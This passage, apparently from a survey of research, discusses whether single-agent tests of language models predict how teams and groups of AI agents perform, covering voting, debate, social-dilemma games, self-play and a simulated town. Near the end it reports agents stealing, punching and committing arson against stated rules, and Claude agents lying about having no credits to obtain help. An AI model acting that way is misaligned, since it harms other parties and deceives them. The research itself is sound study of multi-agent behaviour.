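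On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single agent was right 34 percent of the time on average. In teams of 30 copies of the agent, at least one copy was right on 54 percent of the problems. But when the copies voted on the answer, increasing the team from 2 to 30 members raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 percent of the time. On a second question, it gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time, so its average score is 50 percent. Thirty copies will almost certainly produce at least one right answer to each question. But a large team that votes will usually get the first question right and the second wrong, so it also scores about 50 percent. In general, as a voting team grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is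 right.

A tester can compute the accuracy of a team's vote from repeated answers by one agent. Across 650 combinations of model, task and team size, the computed accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. This close match is expected because the voters never interacted and the computation resampled answers that the same teams had given. It still shows that the computation should use the distribution of answers to each question rather than the average solo score.

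Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise helped much more. Teams of five went from 34 to 62 percent on GSM8K after two rounds of revision. The gain was almost the same with one other agent (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so revising probably helped mainly by letting each agent reason before its final answer. The experiment had no condition in which agents revised without seeing a peer's answer.

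To test averaging, the models answered Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Single agents came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6 percent of the time, and the average of 30 copies did so 33.4 percent. About 87 percent of the squared error came from mistakes that a model's copies shared on a given question, which averaging their answers cannot remove.

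A mixture of five models of similar size from different developers beat its best member on one task but not on the other. Averaged together, the five were off by a factor of about 28, compared with about 63 for the best of them alone. When they voted on questions with right answers, they scored 39.8 percent, 2.5 points below their strongest member. A forecaster who knew only the members' solo scores would not know whether to expect the mixture to help.

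### Declining returns to team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, who also wrote the comparison of voting and averaging, fitted a formula for how many independent agents a team is worth. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that output per person falls as more people work together. The formula is

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

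This is the formula for correlated agents from an earlier section, except that the correlation between two agents is now cN^(−β), so it can fall as the team grows. If β is zero, the correlation stays the same and the team is never worth more than about 1/c agents. If β lies between 0 and 1, each new agent still adds something, but less than the one before.

When 30 copies of a small Qwen model debated difficult multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and β was zero, so the team was equivalent to about 1.2 agents. On hard math problems, 30 debating copies were equivalent to about 1.8 agents, while 30 copies that only reread and revised their own answers were equivalent to about 6. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated c and β from teams of two, three and five, then used them to make predictions for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5 percent for the Qwen model and between 5 and 12 percent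 across the three model families they tried. Two better-known growth curves were off by over 30 percent.

The law predicts how varied the answers are, not how accurate they are. On the math problems, teams' accuracy rose from 10 percent to between 26 and 28 percent. Debate and solitary revision led to nearly the same accuracy, although one left the team with about three times as many effective agents as the other. Unrelated text worked about as well as discussion. Agents that saw answers to other questions instead of their peers' answers gave answers as varied as those of agents that revised alone. The forecast takes little compute, but it requires results from small teams, so it can't be made from tests of one agent.

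In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran single agents and several kinds of team on tasks that require many steps. They then fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the single agent's score and measures of how the team coordinated. In the paper's first version, which covered 180 configurations, the model explained about half of the variation in results it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.51) and picked the best way of organizing the agents in 87 percent of held-out cases. Using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time.

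Predictions this accurate can help in choosing a team, but they are too imprecise to certify one. The figure of 0.51 also overstates how well solo scores alone predict team performance, because the coordination measures, such as how much the agents' work overlaps, come from running teams.

### Weak members and team structure

In a team with different roles, the effect of a weak member depends on its role. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. All five agents initially ran on a strong model, Qwen Plus. The researchers then switched one agent at a time to a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32B. They scored each team on the share of six required functions that its program performed.

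The same weak model, with the same solo scores, did very different amounts of damage depending on its role. The project failed when the model was the engineer, but the completion rate fell by less when it had any other role. As the tester, it even made the work cheaper, because it missed defects and so sent less code back to the engineer.

Teams with several weak members did worse than the weakest-link rule predicts. Their results were close to the product of the separate effects. For example, if a weak product manager alone cuts a team's completion rate to 80 percent of normal and a weak architect alone cuts it to 70 percent, the two together should cut it to 56 percent. A tester could run five teams with one weak member each and use this rule to compute all the other combinations. But Xu and colleagues checked the rule with only one pair of models and added weak members in only one order.

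They also found that teams of identical models just below the ability needed for the project wrote a lot of code and used many tokens (the units of text a model processes) but completed none of the functions, so activity can be a misleading sign of progress.

The same agents can perform differently when organized differently. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, studied simulated wildfire crews of up to 50 agents controlling drones, helicopters, bulldozers and firefighters. They gave some managers work that can proceed in parallel, such as searching different areas, and others work with a fixed order, such as finding a fire before flying a crew to it. Across 25 missions, organizations that people designed on this principle scored 64 percent higher on average than four existing ways of running such teams. Organizations designed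 by a language model scored 44 percent higher. Among the eight language models tested, larger models did not always make better teams.

### Work that divides into parts

A team of agents can outperform its best member when a task is too long for one agent. Anthropic compared a single agent running on Claude Opus 4 with a team in which Opus 4 assigned searches to agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team did 90.2 percent better on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

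The lesson is less clear from a search for software flaws that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents used about 310,000.

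But the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic found that the two methods had a comparable cost per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group's advantage came largely from choosing where to look. Multiplying the independent agents' results by the extra tokens would have predicted about 87 flaws, a third of the number the group found.

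Coordination mattered more when agents had to build on each other's work. In the fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic tracked how many proposed code changes each group merged. At 80 agents, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work. All the games were bad, including those made by the groups that merged most of their changes.

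### Facts that only one member has

Hidden-profile tasks separate a group's ability to reason from its ability to pool information. The experimenter gives all members the same facts favoring a wrong choice, and gives each member other facts that reveal the right choice only when the group combines them. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups of people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

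Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each of several Claude models. In each discussion, four agents considered two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups of agents on the other models 17 to 36 percent of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50 percent expected by chance because the shared facts misled them.

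Every model here could draw the right conclusion from the facts, which is what the single agent's score measures. The score does not measure whether an agent will mention a fact that only it knows, or take such a fact seriously when another agent mentions it.

Small differences in these habits can produce large differences in group performance. If a group of four succeeded only when every member did its part in sharing and using the private facts, and each did so independently with the same probability, success rates of 17, 36 and 85 percent would correspond to individual probabilities of about 64, 77 and 96 percent. The real groups were more complicated, but the calculation shows how a tester could forecast a group's performance from a habit measured in one agent, and why the measurement would have to be accurate.

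### Scoring one model as a teammate

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, try to measure such habits directly. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark tests each model in a team of two to five, with the same teammates for every model. Its 240 tasks fall into eight categories. Two categories cover unsafe or dishonest conduct, and the others include sharing information, handling conflict and taking the initiative.

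In each task, one teammate follows a script of fixed lines and causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or threatening to leave. Language models classify what the tested model writes, and the classification determines the scripted teammate's next line. The other teammates are live language models with facts of their own. Ordinary code checks the result, for instance by comparing the team's answer with a known one.

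Every model does each task in three versions: alone with all the facts, in a team where nothing goes wrong, and in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem. Only tasks that the model solves alone count toward its score, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than an inability to do the task.

All 18 models scored 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused a problem than when it didn't. Google's Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100. General ability explained much of the score, but models of nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points.

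The models handled conflict especially poorly. In one task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood that are worth different amounts to each group, and the aim is to find the split with the highest total value. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split every time when working alone, 84 percent of the time with a normal teammate, and 14 percent of the time with one who applied pressure and threatened to walk away. They asked about this teammate's needs in almost every run but then usually accepted its worse offer. These deals were still worth 95 percent of the best total on average.

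When models failed to take the initiative, they had usually not noticed that anything needed doing. In one task, a supplier announced a price rise, and a colleague on leave had a large order due to be placed after the increase. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, while Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times and protected only its own orders.

The benchmark records how a model responds to situations that other agents create, which is part of what ordinary solo scores leave out. Whether this improves team forecasts is unknown. Wu and colleagues have not yet checked whether models with higher scores improve a team's results on other work by more than their general ability would suggest. Woolley and colleagues did a comparable check for human groups by using their factor to predict the checkers results.

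Tests of single agents will probably predict team behavior only partly, at best. An agent's score depends on how often its scripted teammate misbehaves, and in a real team the rate of misbehavior depends on who the teammates are. Workload also matters, since in an earlier round of the tests three leading models took the initiative in 92 percent of runs on a quiet day and 72 percent on a busy one.

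The benchmark also measures how a model reacts to a teammate who bullies or goes silent, but not how often the model itself bullies or goes silent. Predicting how a team of copies will behave requires both, because a tendency to give in to pressure may hardly matter if none of the copies ever applies any.

Finally, a forecaster has to account for solo ability, which the teammate score leaves out. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score about 65 as teammates, but Fable solved 186 of the 240 tasks alone and Sonnet solved 231. Multiplying each model's teammate score by the share of tasks it solved alone gives a rough success rate over all the tasks of 51 percent for Fable and 63 percent for Sonnet.

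## Social preferences measured one agent at a time, and play in groups

The members of a software team or a fire crew share a goal, but in other groups each member can gain at the expense of the rest, as when several companies' agents draw on the same limited supply of computing time. In such groups, a forecaster needs to know each agent's social preference, meaning how much weight its choices give to others' gains and losses. Economists have long measured people's social preferences and compared them with how the same people behave in groups.

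### Two ways to measure a social preference

One method is to offer a choice between payoffs for oneself and for someone else. Suppose option A gives the chooser 10 tokens and the other person nothing, while option B gives the chooser 6 and the other person 8. A simple model values each option at

U = (1 − a)X + aY,

where X is the chooser's payoff, Y is the other person's, and a is the weight on the other person. Someone with a = 0 values A at 10 and B at 6, and takes A. Someone with a = 0.5 values A at 5 and B at 7, and takes B. The options are equally good at a = 1/3, so this choice shows only whether the chooser's weight is above or below a third. A tester narrows it down by offering many such pairs.

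The other method is to ask how much a person would give for each amount that others might give. This shows whether someone's generosity depends on other people's, which a single weight can't show. Experimenters usually do this with a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player earns

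20 − g + 0.4G,

where g is the player's own contribution and G is the total from all four.

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens overall, but the group receives 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 and the others 24. The game is a social dilemma because each player earns most by contributing nothing, but all of them earn less when nobody contributes than when everyone contributes everything.

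### How far the measurements explain human groups

When people play this game repeatedly, they usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and give less as the game goes on. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested whether individual preferences could explain the decline. They had 140 students in Zurich fill in a table with how much they would contribute for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the other three players might contribute. The answers could affect real earnings, because the table set the contribution of one randomly chosen player in each group.

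About 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23 percent were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Twelve percent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The rest fit no pattern.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups, which the experimenters reshuffled each round to discourage strategic play. In each round, students estimated the others' average contribution and earned a little extra if they were accurate. The experimenters could predict each decision from this estimate and the student's table. For example, a student who expected the others to give 10 tokens on average should give the amount his or her table listed for 10. In half of the sessions, the experimenters ran the ten rounds before the table, to check whether experience changed the answers.

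The predicted contributions clearly correlated with the actual ones, although the students' contributions depended on their expectations even more than the tables implied. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the fall to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that people on average gave somewhat less than they expected others to give. Their expectations then fell too, because each new expectation was a weighted average of the old one and what the others had just contributed.

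Suppose everyone gives 80 percent of what they expect from the others, and after each round moves that expectation halfway toward what the others gave. If everyone starts out expecting 10 tokens, the average contribution falls from 8 in the first round to about 3 in the tenth, although nobody is a free rider. If a quarter of the players are free riders, the average falls from 6 to less than 1. If everyone gave as much as they expected from the others, the average would stay at 10.

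This is good evidence that individual preferences affect what a group does, but weaker evidence that the decline could have been forecast, because the students stated their expectations during the group rounds and the rule for how expectations change came from the same rounds. A forecaster with only the tables would need to get that rule elsewhere.

Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, sorted players into types and used the mix of types in a group to predict how much it would cooperate. Reciprocal players, who gave more when they believed others were giving more, made up 63 percent. The other types were cooperators and free riders. The types' earnings were statistically identical, so a test that scored only each player's earnings would have missed the differences that mattered for the group.

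### Language models in menus and in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of measurement for three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered 15 sets of questions about dividing money with someone else or giving some up for the environment. Most of the sets were established tests for people. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to its own payoff, the other's payoff, inequality and environmental effects.

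The models then played three games of up to five rounds, each with one scripted partner whose rule appeared in the prompt. One was a public goods game. In another, the players risked a loss unless they contributed enough between them, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

In the menus, all three models weighted the other's payoff about as heavily as their own, so a was about 0.5. In the games, a was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also much lower. Abels and colleagues used the menu answers to predict what each model would do in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all three games, all three models took more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, and smaller for Gemma.

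Abels and colleagues gave the models written personas with different priorities, such as one that cared only about the environment. Across these personas, weights estimated in one game generally tracked those in another more closely than the menu weights did, especially for money and the environment. Estimates from one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly. They were less reliable for the overall balance of payoffs, and predictions of the public goods game based on the shared-resource game were less accurate on this balance than that assumption.

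A single weight may not describe an agent in every game. The purely environmental persona produced an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. Every partner was also scripted, so these results show that one single-agent test can predict another, but not that it can predict how a group of models will behave.

### Groups of models compared with groups of people

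In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the four-player game described above for ten rounds, using the same open-weight model for every player in a group. The human benchmark was a contribution of 50 percent of the tokens in the first round and 15 percent in the last, and a model counted as matching if it was reliably within 10 percentage points.

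Eight of eleven models matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions fell, and it had started at just 15 percent. In the same game, the contributions of a short program that cooperated conditionally fell from 48 to 7 percent, much as people's do.

Qwen3-14B and Gemma 2 9B both contributed 50 percent in the first round, but by the tenth Qwen3-14B was still at 50 percent and Gemma was at 99. A test of a single decision would have given them the same score. The program's success shows that responding as people do leads to a decline like theirs. The experiment didn't test whether each model's own measured responses would have predicted how its group played.

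Bin Tareaf also let agents pay to reduce each other's earnings. This option raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models with usable results, by as much as 53 percentage points. A remedy for free riding that works in human experiments could therefore make it worse among AI agents. The models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that companies now use.

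Groups of other models do show a decline in cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. In each of ten rounds, an agent either contributed a fixed amount or kept it. Agents cooperated more when contributions paid more, but cooperation fell to low levels by the last rounds. The prompts stated the number of rounds and gave some agents a selfish personality, and either could have contributed to the decline.

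Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found large differences between models in groups of seven agents that played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a subgroup whose members could pay to reward or punish each other or one without this option, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents running on o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. The figure was 51 percent for o1-preview and zero for four models without such training, including GPT-4o. For the reasoning model o3-mini, it ranged from 0 to 30 percent, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do.

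These are early-2025 models, and o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini had only one run each. The models also differ in more than their reasoning. Bin Tareaf's comparison is better controlled, although the effect is for one model. It used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round, but its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when the prompt asked it to reason step by step first. A social preference measured with reasoning switched off may therefore be useless for predicting the behavior of an agent that reasons before it acts.

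### What could explain the gap

When people fill in a table of contributions, their answers cost them real money. A language model receives nothing in either a menu or a game, so it isn't obvious why its choices should differ between the two. One possible reason is that a menu offering money to a stranger looks like a question about generosity, which developers train models to answer considerately, while a game looks like a problem with a best solution. None of these experiments tests that explanation. A tester can avoid the mismatch between menus and games by putting the agent in the kind of situation it will face and recording what it does.

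Recording actions is not enough if the situations are badly chosen. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, and people often turn down offers of less than about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting gave the responder 40 points, and refusing any lower offer therefore earned more points than accepting it. When models played against themselves, seven of nine never received an offer between 30 and 40, the range where people tend to accept but rejecting would earn more.

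Bin Tareaf therefore showed each model a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50. Only one of twelve models began accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33, which is close to what people usually do. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. This test of single agents gave more information than watching two agents play.

Wording is another likely cause. In the last round of a two-player public goods game, the decision can be the same as a choice from a menu. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to its owner and gives the partner 0.8. Keeping 10 tokens then leaves the agent with 10 and adds nothing to the partner's payoff, which is option A from earlier. Contributing them leaves the agent with 6 and adds 8 to the partner's payoff, which is option B. An agent that picks B from the menu but keeps its tokens in the game is responding to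 how the choice is presented, or has miscalculated the payoffs.

Small changes in how a prompt presents a game can have large effects, though most do little. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, but changes of this kind had clear effects in only 8 of Bin Tareaf's 71 comparisons. Changes to the prompt's content, such as a selfish persona or moral language, had clear effects in 56 of 111. Huynh and colleagues also found that cooperation often collapsed faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than in English. A single-agent test can capture all of these effects if it uses the same prompt as the deployed agent. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, so they can't tell how much of their gap comes from wording.

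An agent may also contribute early to encourage others and stop near the end, which a one-time choice can't reveal. A tester can observe such planning by having one agent play several rounds with scripted partners. Abels and colleagues estimated the agent's preferences together with its tendencies to look only one round ahead, discount later payoffs, repeat its last action or choose at random. Their model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning. It can't fully separate selfishness from ignoring later rounds, since either may lead to a low contribution. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the same game again, but it does matter when the number of rounds changes. Planning also can't fully explain the gap they found, which remained in the final round.

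Missing beliefs about the others can't explain much of that gap either, because the prompt stated the partner's rule. Such beliefs matter more in a group of live agents. Fischbacher and Gächter had to ask people for their beliefs separately, but a tester can show a language model a record of earlier contributions and measure what it contributes next. In the four-player game, the other three can contribute any total from 0 to 60 tokens. If only the last round matters, testing each total 200 times takes 12,200 queries per model. If the whole history matters, there are about 10¹⁶ possible records of the others' totals by the tenth round, so a tester could measure only a sample, as in the naming game with ten letters. None of these experiments with models made such measurements and compared the resulting forecast with the play of a live group.

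## Testing a model against copies of itself

Bin Tareaf filled every seat in the public goods game with copies of one model, a method called self-play. In cross-play, the participants are different models. Self-play is the easiest way to test a live group, because a developer needs only its own model and doesn't have to decide which other models to include and in what numbers. There are far too many possible combinations to test them all.

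Computing may cost little either way if the task is short. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) paid about 170 dollars for the tournament in *SOCIALGYM*, which had 4,588 games between ten models, although seven of the models ran on local hardware.

A forecast based on self-play assumes that the model's partners will reason as it does. This is roughly true when a coding assistant splits a job among workers that run on the same model. It is less likely to be true when a company's purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents that run on other models.

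### Conventions that strangers don't share

Researchers met this problem before language models, when they trained game-playing programs by having them practice with copies of themselves. In a standard example, two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies that train together may settle on the fourth lever and score 1 every time, while another pair settles on the seventh. A player from the first pair scores nothing with a player from the second. Players who have not trained together do best by pulling the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. If they chose at random among the other nine, they would match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

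The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. According to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), specialized programs scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player games with a copy of themselves, but Hu and co-authors reported in 2020 that such programs did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Copies might learn, for example, that a hint about red cards means "discard your oldest card", which would confuse a partner who takes the hint literally.

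Hu and co-authors proposed other-play, a training method that rewards a program for doing well with a partner that may have relabeled the interchangeable parts of the game, such as the nine levers or Hanabi's colors. Private conventions then no longer help. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built Melting Pot (2021) to test for the problem in many games. Programs first learn a game in their own group. Testers then score how well they play it with programs they have never encountered.

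### Language models as partners

Language models may have less trouble with unfamiliar partners, because they learn from much of the same human writing and usually haven't practiced a game with their own copies. Ramesh and colleagues tested this in Hanabi with two models. In teams of copies, averaged over team sizes of two to five, Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and o4-mini scored 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored between these averages. A single Grok player taking a fifth of the turns raised the score by about 1.7 points, while a fifth of the gap between the models is 0.7, so the stronger player may have contributed more than its share.

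In this case, a forecaster could have used the self-play scores as lower and upper limits for the mixed team's score. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models. They also found that models with the same instructions played in different styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, took risks until its team had lost two lives and then became cautious. Clashing styles could still push a mixed team's score below both self-play scores.

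Copies have more difficulty when they need to act differently from each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single round with a copy of themselves and could not communicate. They compared each pair's result with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 matching the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

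Copies mostly scored above 0 in games that reward making the same choice. In games that reward making different choices, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If two copies see the same prompt and each chooses action A over B with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half. If the model always gives the same answer, the probability is zero.

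GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in these games. Copies can do this well only if something distinguishes them. The experimenters ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough for the copies to choose different actions. Deployed copies with identical instructions and no names would lack this cue.

Success in pairs did not carry over to larger groups of copies. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams of two or three copies each. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, although Gemma 4 e4B had been mediocre in most of the two-player games. When players had three options instead of two, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every kind of team game. The researchers left their two strongest models, which might have done better, out of the team games because of the cost.

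### When the copies are opponents

In the party game Werewolves, two of six players are secretly werewolves, and the other four, the villagers, try to identify them and vote them out. In He and colleagues' tournament, GPT-5-mini won 89 percent of its games as the werewolves against villagers running on other models. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the werewolves won 37 percent of the games.

GPT-5-mini is a very good villager, winning 96 percent of its games in that role against other models' werewolves, and it is not a poor werewolf. Self-play win rates cannot show that a model is strong in both roles, because the two sides' rates must add up to 100 percent.

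Self-play would rank GPT-5-mini as the weakest werewolf of the ten models and Gemma 3 12B, with 90 percent, as the strongest. But Gemma was playing against its own villagers, which aimed 59 percent of their daytime votes at a werewolf in the tournament, while GPT-5-mini's villagers aimed 77 percent. A developer that used self-play to estimate how often its agent could deceive other companies' agents could therefore get far too low a number.

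Results against a variety of opponents carried over better. He and colleagues estimated three ratings for each model, one each from its games against the strongest, middling and weakest opponents. The rating changed by 8 points on average, enough to move a model's chances in an even match from 50 to about 51 percent. But that average covers 18 competitive games, and no model was best at all of them.

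### Hundreds of strategies from one model

In Werewolves, one side's loss is the other's gain, but in a social dilemma all the copies can do badly together. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Richard Willis, Joel Leibo and colleagues studied this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each type for each of three games:

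- In the public goods game, contributing costs a player 1 point and produces 2 points, which the whole group shares equally.
- In the collective risk game, contributing also costs 1 point, and every player receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, each player takes either a normal or a double portion of a shared stock, and what remains then partly regrows.

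The common pool is easy to destroy. If a share *c* of the players take the normal portion, *c*/2 of the stock is left after the harvest. When the stock is low, the remainder roughly triples, so the stock changes by a factor of about 3*c*/2 each round. It can recover only if more than two thirds of the players take the normal portion.

Groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 programs played 20 rounds, and each program saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues varied the share of selfish strategies from none to all and played 200 games for each mix. They measured welfare as the group's total earnings, scaled from 0 percent (the lowest possible) to 100 percent (the highest possible).

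In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed when the share of group-minded strategies fell to about 40 percent. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies cooperated more often than the other models' did. In the common pool game, groups of four Gemini strategies did well in every mix. Groups of 64 reached only 50 percent of possible welfare even when all the strategies were group-minded, which a developer testing only four copies would have missed.

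Willis and colleagues also tested each program alone. They gave it all 5,461 possible histories of what three other players could do in a seven-round game and recorded how often it cooperated. In the common pool game, Gemini's group-minded strategies cooperated 33 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Claude's and 67 percent for GPT's. Gemini's low rate fits its failure in large groups, but would not have predicted its success in groups of four, perhaps because a real game includes only a few of those histories.

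### Which strategies spread

The same team then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant from one of the three models and either a selfish or a group-minded instruction. After playing four games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where *d* is the other user's earnings minus one's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copied someone who earned the same half of the time, and someone who earned 0.2 more about 55 percent of the time. A few users also switched at random. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations.

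| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group-minded strategies survive in small groups because some of these groups contain no selfish players and earn much more than the rest. If half of the users are group-minded, about one in 16 groups of four will have no selfish players, but practically no group of 64 will.

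The rules of the public goods game also make cooperation harder in large groups. A contribution always produces 2 points, so the contributor gets back 0.5 points in a group of 4 and only 0.03 in a group of 64. Some of the collapse would therefore probably happen with any players who imitate success. An experimenter could keep the contributor's return the same in every group to find out how much of the collapse comes from size alone.

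The simulation also mixed models, which self-play does not. In the public goods game, groups with a majority of GPT's selfish strategies had come close to the lowest possible welfare. Yet these strategies spread to 65 percent of users when groups of 64 played that game, and to 80 percent in the collective risk game. A strategy that does badly against its own copies can still earn more than the other strategies in a mixed group, so users who choose strategies by their earnings will adopt it.

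Real users may switch assistants more slowly than the simulated ones, since the simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. The results also depended on how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, although larger groups remained at greater risk. Willis and colleagues present their findings as signs of risk, not precise predictions.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

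*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents for 15 days in a much richer setting: five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. The agents had more than 120 tools, lasting memories and a town hall where they could vote on new rules. They needed energy to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and burning down buildings.

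Four of the towns each ran on a single model, while the fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town had no recorded crimes, and all ten agents survived. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but they committed 683 crimes, according to SAN's news story *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. The same story gives 183 crimes for the Grok 4.1 Fast town, where every agent was dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but all of them died. In the mixed town, the agents committed 237 crimes and three of them survived.

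Multiplying each model's crime rate in its own town by the number of actions its agents took in the mixed town predicts about 390 crimes in total, well above the actual 237. A real forecaster would not have known the number of actions in advance. Most of the error comes from Grok, whose agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions among copies and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think better-behaved neighbors restrained them. Another possibility is that Grok agents retaliate, so they commit fewer crimes when fewer agents attack them.

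Claude's agents changed in the other direction, but very little. One of the two in the mixed town stole twice and apparently punched someone once, and the other committed no crimes. That is 3 crimes in 8,168 actions, not counting any use of a tool for intimidating other agents. At this rate, the ten agents in the all-Claude town would have committed about 15 crimes if they were equally active, but they committed none. The difference may therefore be real, but it is based on one agent in one run.

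The crime count also left out lies in the all-Claude town. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against their credit records and confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which an agent asked others for help, saying it had no credits left, when it still had some. At the same rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have told three or four such lies, but the researchers confirmed none. Testing Claude among copies missed the few thefts it committed in the mixed town but revealed a kind of lying that was not confirmed there.

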